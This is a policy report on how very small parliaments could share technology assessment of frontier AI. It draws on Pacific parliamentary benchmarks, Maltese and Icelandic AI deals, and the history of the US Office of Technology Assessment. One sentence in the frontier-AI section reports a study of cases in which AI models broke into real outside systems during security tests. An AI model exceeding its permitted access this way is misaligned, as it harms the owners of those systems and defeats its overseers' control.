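# Shared technology assessment for small legislatures facing frontier AI

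## What technology assessment is and why small legislatures lack it

Technology assessment is organised analysis, for decision-makers, of what a technology can do, whom it will affect and what the policy options are. Some legislatures have a standing office for it. The US Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995, and several European parliaments have similar offices now. Small legislatures, meaning the parliaments of states and self-governing territories with up to about one million people, rarely do. Few employ anyone to analyse technology, yet they vote on budgets and bills that can bring advanced AI into hospitals, police forces and tax offices.

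The European offices belong to a network called European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA). EPTA's *What is Technology Assessment?* divides the work into three parts. The cognitive part gives an overview of the knowledge that bears on a policy question. The normative part uses dialogue to help people form an opinion. The pragmatic part provides a process that helps people reach a decision. Recent projects by EPTA's members cover AI agents, antibiotic resistance, weight-loss drugs and data centres in space.

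Suppose a health ministry wants to buy an AI system that reads patients' messages and decides who sees a nurse first. An assessment would establish what such systems get wrong, and for which patients. It would bring nurses, patients and members of parliament together to discuss which errors they could tolerate. It would then set out the likely consequences of buying the system, trying it in one clinic, requiring a nurse to check every decision, or refusing it, and would reach the committee before the vote.

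Government science advice may draw on the same experts and studies as technology assessment, but a government's adviser works for the side that wants to buy the system. EPTA's *Organisational rules* reflect this distinction by requiring a full member to serve a parliament and have its own budget and secretariat. Legal research answers a narrower question, such as whether the purchase complies with privacy law, and a lawyer can answer it correctly without knowing that the software misreads messages in the local language. Testing of AI models is also narrower. Testers, who work for developers, public institutes or research groups, measure how a model behaves under set conditions. A committee can learn from their results how often a model failed on a given set of medical questions, but not whether an island with two doctors should rely on it. A technology assessment considers the law and the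 test results, along with the people affected and the alternatives.

### How small these parliaments are

The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA), which links 180 parliaments and legislatures, runs the *CPA Small Branches Network* for national and sub-national legislatures that serve up to one million inhabitants. Its members include Belize, Seychelles, the Isle of Man and the Indian state of Sikkim.

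Some of these parliaments have assessed themselves, with help from a visiting team, against the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA) benchmarks, a list of minimum standards for a democratic legislature. Most of the Pacific figures below come from those assessments, published in the CPA's *Niue Benchmarks for Democratic Legislatures* (2025), *Kiribati Benchmarks for Democratic Legislatures* (which gives 45 members on one page and 46 on another) and *Vanuatu Benchmarks for Democratic Legislatures* (2025). Nauru's figures come from CPA Australia Region's *Nauru Parliament undertakes CPA Benchmarks self assessment*. Iceland's constitution fixes its parliament at 63 members, and Liechtenstein's fixes its parliament at 25. Barbados elects 30 members to its lower house.

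| Legislature | Population (approx.) | Members | Residents per member (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niue | 1,600 | 20 and a Speaker | 80 |
| Nauru | 12,000 | 19 | 630 |
| Liechtenstein | 41,000 | 25 | 1,600 |
| Kiribati | 135,000 | 45 | 3,000 |
| Barbados (lower house) | 280,000 | 30 | 9,300 |
| Vanuatu | 325,000 | 52 | 6,300 |
| Iceland | 390,000 | 63 | 6,200 |

Small legislatures have too few members to spread the work across, because a parliament of twenty has to deal with much the same range of subjects as one of several hundred. They have plenty of members for their population by the standard of the British House of Commons, where each member represents about 100,000 people.

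The number of staff matters more for technology assessment than the number of members. Niue's assembly has four full-time officials: the Clerk, an Assistant Clerk, a Hansard Officer who produces the record of debates, and an adviser to the Speaker. None is a researcher. Kiribati has one secretary for each of its three standing committees, who does the administrative, research and procedural work. When the parliament set up two temporary committees, it had to find their secretaries elsewhere. Vanuatu's secretariat is far larger, with about 80 posts, but several were vacant in July 2025, including some in senior management.

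Dedicated research posts are scarcer still. Solomon Islands, also under a million people, has a parliamentary research service that writes confidential papers and gives oral briefings at members' request. The National Parliament of Solomon Islands' *Library Services* page lists its subjects as law, politics, land tenure, ethnic tension, logging, the economy and tourism. One reason the page gives for the service is that members receive a flood of unsolicited printed material designed to sway decisions. Tuvalu had fewer resources. Its parliamentary library had two staff, a vacant head's post and 200 Australian dollars a year for new material, according to an entry that the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, archived in 2013. This may have improved since.

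### What size does to scrutiny

The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *Navigating Challenges, Exploring Priorities*, written for the association's October 2025 conference, describes parliaments with a single clerk and a few assistants, members who are also ministers, and committees that lack power and resources or do not exist. Members without research staff rely on outside information or the executive's proposals. The briefing summarises other organisations' reports and has no data of its own, so its claims need checking against particular parliaments.

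Most of them hold in Niue. Four of its twenty members form the cabinet, and several committees include at least one minister, who may then examine the government's own bill. The CPA's visitors recommended taking ministers off the committees. That is hard because Niue has nine committees of four to six members each, or 36 to 54 seats, and the sixteen members outside the cabinet would have to fill between two and three and a half seats each. The committees also have no secretary, no means of hiring outside experts and no power to summon people or papers. That power belongs to the Speaker, whose requests do not always get a prompt answer. The committees examine bills but start few inquiries of their own.

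Kiribati's constitution allows a cabinet of up to 13 in a parliament of 45. Ministers need not put regulations before parliament, and the official gazette was not operating when the CPA's visitors came in February 2024. People they met found it hard to tell which regulations were in force. This matters for AI because a government can adopt a great deal of software through regulations and contracts without presenting a bill.

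Vanuatu's parliamentary committees have good rules, yet they too run few inquiries of their own. Ministers may not sit on them, they may summon witnesses and documents, and the government must reply to their reports within 90 days. But the officials who clerk the committees do so on top of other duties, and the committees have too little money to engage specialists. Rules of procedure can deal with the conflict of interest that arises when ministers review their own work, but they do not provide anyone able to read a technical contract. A Speaker who wants better scrutiny of AI would need to address both the conflict of interest and the lack of expertise.

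Members get their information mostly from the government. In Kiribati the government must submit a bill and its explanatory memorandum 25 days before presenting it; in Vanuatu members receive a bill at least ten days before the sitting. A member who wants to know whether the hospital software works, and who has no researcher, will ask the health ministry. Kiribati partly remedies this by holding briefing meetings on bills before each sitting week, which members value and attend in good numbers. The CPA's visitors praised the meetings and added that the information given there has to be fair and impartial. The meetings would be a very good place for an assessment office to present its work, but someone outside the ministry would have to prepare the material.

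A weak opposition makes matters worse, since the opposition usually has the motive to investigate the government. According to the briefing from the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA), some small parliaments have no opposition. In Barbados, one party won all 30 seats in the lower house in 2018 and again in 2022, and each time there was no leader of the opposition until a member of the winning party crossed the floor. The public accounts committee, which examines government spending, is the check most likely to survive in such conditions. In many Commonwealth countries, including Vanuatu, an opposition member chairs it. Nauru's public accounts committee is the only standing committee that oversees ministries, according to the CPA's *Parliament of Nauru*. Such a committee can ask what an AI system cost and whether it worked as promised, though often after the government has signed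 the contract.

Small legislatures arguably make up for some of their lack of staff through close ties among members and with constituents. The CPA's briefing notes that a small membership makes direct, informal collaboration easier. In the foreword to *State of Democracy in the Pacific* (2025), a study by the intergovernmental body International IDEA, a political leader from Vanuatu writes that democracy in the region "begins in local communities and associations" and lives in communal decisions. The assessments offer some support for this. Members in Kiribati regularly and informally ask constituents what they think of proposed laws, and a committee there meets mayors to check whether ministries have acted on matters raised in parliament. In Niue hardly anyone petitions the assembly. Some people told the CPA's visitors that this was because members are so close to their villages, while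 others blamed the petitions system.

These accounts are the impressions of people inside the system, and none of them measured whether closeness helps catch more of a government's mistakes. It plausibly does for mistakes that residents can see. If the hospital's software keeps sending the wrong people home, a member with 80 constituents will hear about it within days. But word of mouth will not reveal that the software performs worse on one group of patients, because each patient sees only their own case, or that the supplier changed the underlying model in the spring. Closeness can also make criticism harder, since the person best placed to criticise a ministry's purchase may be a cousin or former colleague of the official who made it.

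### Frontier AI in places that build none

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in a few countries build these models. A model that counted as frontier last year may no longer qualify and may now be cheap.

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best downloadable models are Chinese, and Sebastian Raschka calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) that the leading one trails by about three months. Frontier models now work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also proved or refuted famous conjectures in mathematics. Control over these models is less advanced. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity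 incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests.

Frontier AI affects even countries with no AI industry. Their residents use the same chatbots as everyone else, their ministries buy software that contains the same models, and attackers can reach their networks as easily as any others. CyberScoop reported a marked rise since September in attacks that pair automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access ("UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks", November 2026). A small country usually has no say in how developers build and test the models.

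Franklin De Vrieze of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which supports parliaments abroad, argues in the University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance* that AI lets governments analyse information and act on it faster, which shifts power towards the executive unless legislatures and courts keep up. De Vrieze expects the shift to be worse in countries that import the technology, where parliaments may not understand the systems their governments run. The article's examples are surveillance systems that Chinese companies supplied to Ecuador, Zimbabwe and Serbia, where agencies used them with little parliamentary oversight. All three countries have far more than a million people, and the article illustrates the effect without measuring it. Its reasoning applies more strongly, however, to an assembly with four officials.

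De Vrieze proposes that parliaments adopt AI and train their people to use it. That would save clerks time on transcripts and summaries. But a parliament that did only this would be using one imported AI system to judge another, and it would still need someone who could tell when the system it relied on was wrong.

Few parliaments had rules on AI when the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the worldwide association of national parliaments, last surveyed them in detail. Its *World e-Parliament Report 2024* is based on answers from 115 parliaments and chambers between October 2023 and January 2024. Only 11% said they were bound by laws on the use of AI, and 14% had internal procedures or regulations on it. Parliaments in the Pacific and sub-Saharan Africa generally trailed in digital maturity, which was best predicted by a country's income. The figures are almost three years old and cover parliaments'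 use of technology in their own work, not their scrutiny of governments. Interest has grown since then. In 2026 the Speakers of the UK and its Overseas Territories met in the Cayman Islands to discuss AI and parliamentary democracy.

### Three tests of advice

Hiring an analyst, or joining the regional office that the CPA's briefing suggests island nations could fund together, would not by itself guarantee advice that members use. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash and colleagues, 2003), the standard account of what makes expert advice effective, identifies three qualities. Advice is salient when it answers a question that decision-makers face now, credible when its evidence and reasoning are technically sound, and legitimate when the people it affects accept how the advisers produced it, including whose views they heard and whether they treated opponents fairly.

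Cash and colleagues concluded that scientific advice is more likely to be effective when its producers raise all three qualities together. However, efforts to raise one often lower another. Although their evidence came from environmental and development programmes, not from parliaments or AI, the same trade-offs appear in the hospital case. Officials at the health ministry could write the assessment in a week and would know what the committee needed, but the opposition would not trust it. Although a foreign university would bring expertise that nobody on the island could match, its report might arrive after the vote and might assume that the hospital has specialists on call. Public meetings in every village would give people a fair hearing but could leave the committee with strong opinions about a system that no one present had examined.

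A large country can reduce these conflicts by dividing the work among people who do not depend on one another, but a very small country has few such people. The only local doctor interested in software may be the one advising the ministry to buy it, and a committee that excluded that doctor to protect legitimacy would lose most of its local knowledge. Outside analysts have no stake in the purchase, but they know less about the clinics and answer to someone else.

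## Sorting the AI questions that can be shared from those that are local

Most questions about frontier AI combine facts an analyst abroad can find out, such as how often a model misreads a medical question, with facts only local people know, such as whether a hospital's only night nurse has time to check the model's decisions. A small legislature that separates the two can leave much of the work to others and use its limited time to collect facts that nobody else will.

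Three classes are enough to sort AI questions. Model questions are about what a model can do and how it fails. The answers are much the same everywhere, so one good analysis serves every parliament. Local questions are about how people in a country use AI or how it affects them. The answers depend on contracts, staffing, power supply and family incomes, which no foreign institute will look into. Rule questions are about what a law or policy would do in that country. Analysts can study other countries' experience with a rule once for every parliament, but it is for members to judge whether the rule suits their own courts, police and politics.

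A topic such as AI in schools usually contains questions of more than one class, so it helps to write out the questions before sorting them. The table lists and sorts eleven questions. Independent evaluators are public institutes and research groups that test AI models but do not sell them. Deepfakes are realistic fake recordings or images of real people, made with AI.

| Question | Class | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
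|---|---|---|---|
| How well can current models break into a network without expert help? | Model | Tests under set conditions; reports of real attacks | Independent evaluators, developers, large countries' cyber agencies |
| Which public services would stop if attackers got into the government's network? | Local | List of systems and backups; who must receive a warning | Ministries, government IT office, foreign donors |
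| What has the government agreed to in its contract with an AI company? | Local | Price, data terms, renewal and exit clauses | The ministry that signed, the company |
| Do pupils learn more with AI tools? | Model | Studies comparing pupils with and without the tools | Universities |
| Which AI tools do our schools use, and for what? | Local | Survey of teachers; list of licences | Education ministry, teachers' union |
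| How well do models work in our language? | Local, if few people speak it | Tests that native speakers write and mark | Language institutes, teachers, broadcasters |
| Can voters or software recognise a deepfake? | Model | Detection experiments | Universities, independent evaluators |
| Should we ban deepfakes of candidates before an election? | Rule | Other countries' laws and how they enforced them; how rumours spread here; how fast courts act | Foreign parliaments and electoral bodies; local electoral commission, police and courts |
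| Can our grid and water supply carry a proposed data centre? | Local | Demand in megawatts, spare capacity, water use, who pays for new plant | Utilities, the data centre's developer |
| How many jobs in our main industry could AI remove? | Local | Number of people doing each task, set against what models can do | Employers, unions, tax and social security offices |
| Should an official have to approve every AI decision on benefits? | Rule | Studies of how well people catch AI errors; officials and cases here | Universities and foreign auditors; local benefits office |

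Developers and evaluators have little commercial reason to test a model in a language with a few hundred thousand speakers, so the speakers may have to test it themselves, even though performance in a language seems like a question about the model.

A 20-megawatt data centre that runs constantly uses about 175 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. That is nearly a fifth of the supply on an island that generates 900 gigawatt-hours a year, and the utility can say within days whether it has that much to spare.

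The jobs question also depends on local numbers. Suppose AI removes a quarter of the jobs in an industry. If the industry employs 20% of the workforce, as a dominant one can in a small economy, 5% of all jobs disappear. If it employs 2%, as it might in a large country, the loss is 0.5%. A foreign forecast for the economy as a whole would not show this difference.

### Contracts, schools and networks

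Malta, with about 570,000 people, has the best-documented contract. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement with the Maltese government that gives citizens who complete a course developed by the University of Malta a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the company's chatbot. More than 29,000 people started within seven weeks, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026).

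On 14 October Darren Carabott, an opposition member, asked the minister, Silvio Schembri, in a parliamentary question to lay the agreement before the house. Schembri refused on 3 November because it contained commercially sensitive information, but offered to let Carabott see it in confidence. He said about 50,000 people had applied for the course and about 32,000 had finished it, but gave no price and did not say what either side had to do, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*.

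A committee could still estimate a ceiling on the cost. ChatGPT Plus sells for about 20 dollars a month, so a year for 32,000 people would cost roughly 7.7 million dollars at the list price. The government may have paid far less, or nothing at all if OpenAI regards the free year as marketing. In that case the committee would want to know what happens when the free year ends and people have got used to the service. A confidential reading would not help much, since Carabott could not quote the terms in debate. It would probably be more useful to press for a version with the trade secrets blacked out that still showed the cost, the duration, how to end the agreement, and what the company may do with the text people type.

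In the schools case, local sources corrected a company's account. Anthropic had announced one of the world's first national AI education pilots in Iceland. ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, published a correction, *Iceland’s AI Pilot in Education*, drawing on Iceland's education directorate and teachers' union. The pilot was due to last six months and involved about 7% of primary and secondary teachers. Around 300 of them received Google's Gemini and about 260 Anthropic's Claude. Taking part was voluntary, and the directorate said it had not decided whether schools should use such tools at all. ETUCE campaigns against commercial influence in education and its tone shows it, but the figures are specific and came from people close to the project. A parliament elsewhere that relied on the announcement could easily have concluded that Iceland had put AI into all its schools.

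The results of the pilot are less clear. *Preparing Teachers for the Age of AI*, by the Icelandic Teachers' Union, which advised on the project, reports that teachers became more confident with AI and understood its ethical problems better. It gives no measurements and does not say whether pupils learned more.

Iceland's legislators have to look abroad for evidence of how AI affects pupils' learning. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched more than 800 papers and found 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Pupils did better at maths practice and writing while they had an AI tool, but results were mixed once they worked without it. Chatbots that guide a pupil through the steps looked more promising than general-purpose ones. Teachers spent less time preparing lessons, with no loss of quality. One analyst could follow this literature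 for ten parliaments. The findings may not apply to Icelandic pupils, because much of the research they reviewed involved adults or lasted only a short time, and a survey of teachers cannot show whether they do.

Cyberattacks raise both model questions and local ones. In August, Ganivatu (2026) reported in *Fiji urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI-driven threats rise* that criminals increasingly use AI against Fiji, which has just over 900,000 people. Two months later, the United States warned of a suspected cyberattack on a regional organisation in Suva, as PINA reported in *U.S warns of suspected China-linked cyberattack on Suva-based regional organisation* (2026). Prime Minister Sitiveni Rabuka then said that nobody had brought the matter to his office, though the responsible ministry was monitoring it, according to Matairakula (2026) in *Ministry probes suspected cyberattack on regional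 organisation*. Neither report of the suspected attack linked it to AI. But who in government receives a warning, and how soon, would matter just as much in an AI-assisted attack, and no international threat report will contain that information.

Foreign governments hold some of the information needed to answer local questions. *United States strengthen Tonga's cybersecurity infrastructure* (Maea, 2026) reported that American officials are helping Tonga move its critical government data to secure systems. A Tongan committee that wanted to know where the data is and who controls access might have to ask the US State Department as well as its own ministry.

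Larger countries' experience helps with the technical side. ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026) reports that Canada's government detected an intrusion that apparently involved AI tools. Jamaica Gleaner's *Canada confirms gov't data stolen in cyberattack* (2026) reports that the government then confirmed attackers had stolen data and said it had temporarily shut several websites. If Canadian investigators publish how the attackers got in, every small state can use the findings, but Tonga would still need to determine for itself how long its customs service can work on paper.

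### Finding the local facts

Parliaments can begin overseeing AI without an AI law. In November 2025, more than 200 members and staff of parliaments met in Kuala Lumpur for a conference that ended in a declaration on parliaments and AI. *Report into the Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future*, by Blythyn and Price, two members of the Welsh Parliament who attended, records the resulting advice. Parliaments should map where government already uses AI and audit existing law before rushing into new Acts, and use the oversight tools they have in the meantime. Wales has about three million people, but this sequence suits smaller parliaments even better, because the early steps need a persistent clerk more than a technical expert.

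The map starts with one letter to every ministry and public body, asking for each system:

- what it does, and which decisions about people it makes or influences
- who supplies it, which AI model it contains, and whether the supplier can change the model without asking
- how many people it affects, and what an official checks before a decision takes effect
- what it costs, when the contract ends, and where the data goes
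- what has gone wrong so far

Some ministries will answer "none" in good faith, because suppliers add AI to ordinary software through updates. The clerk should compare the replies with the budget and the list of large contracts, and put the same questions to the main suppliers. Services that span several departments are also easy to miss. *New servizz.gov portal aims to make government services simpler* (The Malta Independent, 2026) describes Malta's new public services portal, which uses AI and groups services around events in people's lives. A department might reasonably leave the portal off its own list.

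In some countries one office may already have most of the answers. In July 2026 Malta set up an AI council, chaired by the government's chief AI officer, to oversee AI projects across the administration and reduce duplication, according to The Malta Independent's *Government establishes Artificial Intelligence Governance Council* (2026). To do that, the council will have to know which projects exist. However, the announcement mentioned no role for parliament, and a committee should check any list it gets from the executive against other records.

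The legal audit identifies which existing laws apply to each line of the map. Data protection law, for example, probably covers the patients' messages that the hospital software sorts. Medical liability may cover the nurse who follows the software's advice but not the supplier. Discrimination law may forbid worse treatment of one group, but it has little effect if nobody records errors by group. In a country without a data protection law, the legal gap extends well beyond AI.

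South Africa, a far larger country, has done part of this exercise. *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026), a summary of an Inter-Parliamentary Union webinar, reports that a South African committee found that laws on personal information and cybercrime were not designed for biased algorithms, automated decisions or synthetic content. The committee intends to amend existing laws, starting with the one on electronic communications.

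Members can then use the map in written questions, hearings and budget scrutiny. A written question takes little effort, and as the Maltese case shows, even a refusal puts on record what the government will not disclose. A hearing lets a committee question the official who relies on a system alongside the company that sells it. Budget scrutiny gives the most leverage, because a committee can refuse to approve money for any system whose line on the map is blank. In a parliament of twenty, the public accounts committee could do all this without a new body. Ireland, with over five million people, has a separate committee that examines AI in every department. Its deputy chair told the IPU webinar that a permanent committee may be the best long-term arrangement.

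A bill comes last and covers any gaps that remain after the audit. If the only gap in the hospital case is that nobody records errors by patient group, a clause in the next contract may fill it sooner than a statute would.

### Two ways to sort wrongly

One mistake is to treat a question about AI models as local and pay for an analysis that already exists. CPA UK's *Artificial Intelligence in Security Workshop* (2025), the report of a meeting attended by members from Belize, Saint Lucia, Jersey, Guernsey and eleven other legislatures, put the usual cost of a national AI strategy at 250,000 to 1.5 million dollars. It added that the technology has often moved on before the strategy is ready. Two-thirds of Commonwealth countries had no such strategy at the time. Much of a national strategy explains what AI can do, and that part would be the same for any country. Legislatures can also borrow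 from other parliaments, since more than 60 national parliaments have taken some action on AI, according to Digital Watch's *IPU webinar explores parliamentary action on AI*.

The opposite mistake is to copy another country's answer to a local question. Ireland divides enforcement of the European Union's AI law among 15 sectoral regulators. Doing the same in Niue would require almost as many regulators as there are assembly members outside the cabinet. Deepfake laws transfer just as badly. Participants at the CPA UK workshop heard that existing laws often fail to deal with AI-generated disinformation, which is a good reason to study other countries' bans. But where one party holds every seat, an official with the power to declare a recording fake could also suppress a genuine one.

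Faster drafting makes it easier to import policies from elsewhere. According to CPA UK, the Commonwealth Secretariat's StrategusAI tool cuts the time needed to draft an AI strategy from 9–12 months to six days. Users can adapt a policy to local conditions with the tool, but finding out what those conditions are takes longer than six days. South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy in 2026 after public commenters observed, among other things, that AI had written some sections.

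Importing another country's answer to a local question is probably a worse mistake than duplicating analysis that could be shared. Duplication wastes money, but an auditor can see the expense. An imported answer looks finished, so nobody asks local utilities, nurses or customs officers. A committee chair can catch this mistake before the vote by asking which statements in the assessment rest on facts collected in the country.

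## The US Office of Technology Assessment and its successors

For two decades, the US Congress employed people in its Office of Technology Assessment to check the sources of assessments for committee chairs. The office was far bigger than a small legislature could afford, but its records show how a parliament can get advice that both sides trust, what that advice costs and how a parliament can lose it.

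In the 1960s Congress had much the same problem as a legislator in Kiribati who can ask only the health ministry. The experts who testified about a federal programme usually worked for the agency that would spend the money, according to Kate Kohn's *I Want My OTA* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Representative Charles Mosher complained in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute that October, and it opened in January 1974.

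### A board that neither party controlled

A Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives governed the office. Each chamber sent three members from each party, regardless of which party held the majority, and the chair alternated between the Senate and the House every two years. A study therefore needed votes from both parties, and either party could block one. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director sooner. These rules still stand in law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, updated in 2020. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the act that created it.

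An outside advisory council of twelve also reviewed the office's work when the board asked. Ten members came from science, industry and education. The other two were the heads of the Congressional Research Service and the government's auditor, the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

Board members spent little time supervising the office. In the early 1980s the board met about four times a year, for less than an hour on average. It usually approved the director's proposals by acclamation because the office's staff had already settled disagreements with the members' aides. These details come from *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

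A committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could request a full assessment. A chair could also pass on a request from the committee's senior minority member. Most requests came from the two jointly, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). A joint request gave both parties a stake in the question before anyone had written an answer. Any member could ask for something smaller, such as a briefing or a background paper.

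Congress gave the office power to obtain information from any federal agency, and its board could issue subpoenas. The act that created the office forbade it to run laboratories, so its staff worked largely with evidence that others had produced, as a small legislature would have to.

For each major assessment, the staff recruited an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, trade unions and consumer groups. Opponents sat on the same panel and criticised the same drafts, so the staff could hear the best objections from companies and their critics in time to address them before publication.

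The reports were options papers, which set out courses of action and their consequences without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 2006 that members often do not want to be told what to do, but do want a trustworthy account of their choices, with the pros and cons of each. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, thought this gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because somebody has to decide which effects and options to study. The objection is fair. A paper on the hospital software that compared costs and error rates but left out nurses' workload would make buying the system look better without recommending it, though a nurse on the panel would probably notice the omission.

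### What a full assessment took

Warner counted 15 stages in a full assessment. The staff consulted the committee and wrote a proposal. The board considered whether the issue was, or was likely to become, a national one involving significant policy choices, whether the office had the money and methods to study it, and whether it could add something that others could not. A team of about three people then planned the work, convened the panel and hired contractors for much of the research.

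The panel usually met three times. As many as 75 to 100 outside reviewers from agencies, companies and universities might comment on the draft. The team decided which comments to accept, but it had to respond to the main criticisms. The director received a memo listing these criticisms and the team's responses, and sent it to the board with the final draft. After the board's review, which took about two weeks, the office released the report to Congress and the public.

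A finished OTA report was 200 to 300 pages long, took one to two years, and cost an average of $500,000, or about $1 million at 2019 prices. House members serve two-year terms, so a study could easily outlast the Congress that requested it.

The office's budget rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. In 2019 dollars, it rose from $8.6 million to $33.4 million, with a peak of $35.1 million in 1992. Its reported staff grew from 42 in 1974 to 151 in 1977. Congress then capped the number of employees at 130 and raised the cap in steps to 143 by 1985. Reported staffing reached 210 in 1993, perhaps because the office had started to count its contractors.

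For this money Congress received 755 reports, or about 35 a year. These included background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments, of which the office completed 15 to 20 a year in the early 1980s. The staff also testified and gave briefings, which reached committees much faster than reports. One study examined a Social Security Administration plan to buy computers. Representative James Walsh, arguing for the office's survival in 1995, told the House that the study had helped save 368 million dollars, about 17 times the office's annual budget. The figure is a supporter's, but the example shows where a small legislature might look for savings, since reviewing a government's software purchases doesn't require new scientific findings.

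### The troubles of 1977 and the missile-defence paper

Members of Congress did not trust the office at first. By 1977 its founding director, Emilio Daddario, had resigned, a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over, and Congress had cut its budget. Some board members had their own aides working inside it. Erica Goldman tells this history in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). Representative Marjorie Holt, a Republican, left the board complaining that Kennedy dominated the office. Daddario's departure may have had little to do with the quarrel. In his resignation letter, in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977*, he explained that leaving after the first phase of the office's development had always been the plan.

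In response, the board stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing advisory panels, though its members still decided which studies went ahead and reviewed full assessments before release. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, prioritized staying out of partisan fights.

A short paper on missile defence tested the arrangement. In spring 1983, as interest grew in President Reagan's proposed shield against ballistic missiles, the office expected Congress to ask for a study. It commissioned Ashton Carter, a former employee then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later became US defence secretary, to examine whether weapons in space could provide such a shield. Carter visited the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in October. In November, with the work about half done, the Democratic senator Paul Tsongas and the Republican senator Larry Pressler asked the office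 to publish the findings before a hearing in April 1984.

Carter and a colleague showed a draft to an Army official in March. Board members received the paper on 23 April, Pressler released it the next day, and Gibbons read from it at the hearing on 25 April. The work had taken about a year and cost 29,700 dollars, 300 dollars less than the amount for which the director needed the board's approval. Carter concluded that the prospect of successful defence with these weapons was too remote to be a basis for national policy.

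The Defense Department asked the office to withdraw the paper, alleging many errors. Gibbons had three outside analysts review it. They commended the paper and advised against withdrawing it, and the office refused the request. Goldman saw this as the moment the office proved its independence.

Warner presented the same events as a scandal. Carter had links to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the missile programme, and Warner considered the three reviewers unsympathetic to it too. An Army official had warned that the draft contained sensitive material, yet the office published it without formal clearance. The office's advisory council told Gibbons it was dissatisfied with the study.

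Much of this criticism concerned procedure, and some of it was justified whatever one thinks of missile defence. The board never approved the paper, because it was a background paper. Readers still took it for the office's official verdict, which gave it authority the office had earned through panels, outside reviewers and board approval. A small legislature would mostly publish short papers, so it would run this risk all the time.

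The office won over many of its opponents, but never all of them. In 1988 the Associated Press called it a "nonpartisan player" in a headline. That same year Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, accused it of being obsessed with proving Reagan's programme wrong.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, and in December the Senate Republican caucus voted to recommend abolishing the office. In the House, the subcommittee that drafts Congress's own budget left the office out. Members then voted three times within twelve hours on an amendment to save it. The amendment passed, then lost by one vote after party leaders pressured members and the presiding officer closed the voting early, and then passed by a wide margin. The Senate rejected a similar amendment. The committee that reconciled the two bills tied on the question, so the Senate's version prevailed,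 and the office closed on 29 September 1995.

One explanation is partisan hostility, though some of the office's strongest defenders in 1995 were Republicans. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* in the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*, argues that a successful, nonideological source of advice infuriated the conservative movement. Republicans had accused the office of bias for years. But Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican who chaired the board, led the campaign to save it. Senator Orrin Hatch, who in 1984 had asked the Senate's ethics committee to review the office, co-sponsored the Senate amendment. Even Representative Ron Packard, whose subcommittee cut the money, told the House that the office had done a good job.

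Budget cutting explains the timing better. The new leadership had promised to shrink government and wanted to start with Congress itself. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it became a symbol of that promise, although it was only a twentieth of the size of the General Accounting Office. Packard argued that other agencies could do the same work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* notes that critics had made this argument since before the office existed. House rules made the office harder to save because any amendment had to offset its own cost. Supporters therefore proposed taking the money from the Library of Congress, and the Librarian lobbied members against them. But closing the office saved very little, so the wish to save money does not explain why so few members were prepared to fight for it.

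Goldman blames a lack of demand, arguing that too few members ever used the office. Of the three tests of advice, Goldman argues, it met credibility and legitimacy but never salience. The office's supporters would have disputed this. Houghton said that it served 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year, and Senator Ernest Hollings told the Senate that it received far more requests than it could accept.

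These claims are compatible if demand came mainly from committee leaders. A chair who had commissioned a study knew what the office could do, while most other members of Congress might never have dealt with it. Representative Vic Fazio, one of its defenders, conceded in the debate that Congress had not always used the office as much as it should have. Late reports made this worse. Robert Walker, a Republican who chaired the House science committee in 1995, wrote in 2001 that reports too often came well after the decisions they were meant to inform.

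With a tie at the last stage, any of these causes could have tipped the result. Low use is the one a legislature can do something about. It cannot control when the next cuts come or which party wins the next election, but it can make sure that most members have received something useful by then.

### What filled the gap

In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 for GAO to try a technology assessment. GAO chose biometric identification at the border, consulted 35 outside experts at two meetings and published its report in November 2002. It completed only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020. After Congress asked for more, GAO created a science and technology team in 2019 with 49 staff and planned to expand it to between 100 and 140. The team later grew to more than 100.

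GAO's work on AI is also useful outside the United States. Its AI accountability framework, published in 2021, gives auditors questions to ask an agency about the governance, data, performance and monitoring of an AI system. A clerk could adapt them for the letter to ministries at no cost. In 2025 GAO published an assessment of the environmental and human effects of generative AI.

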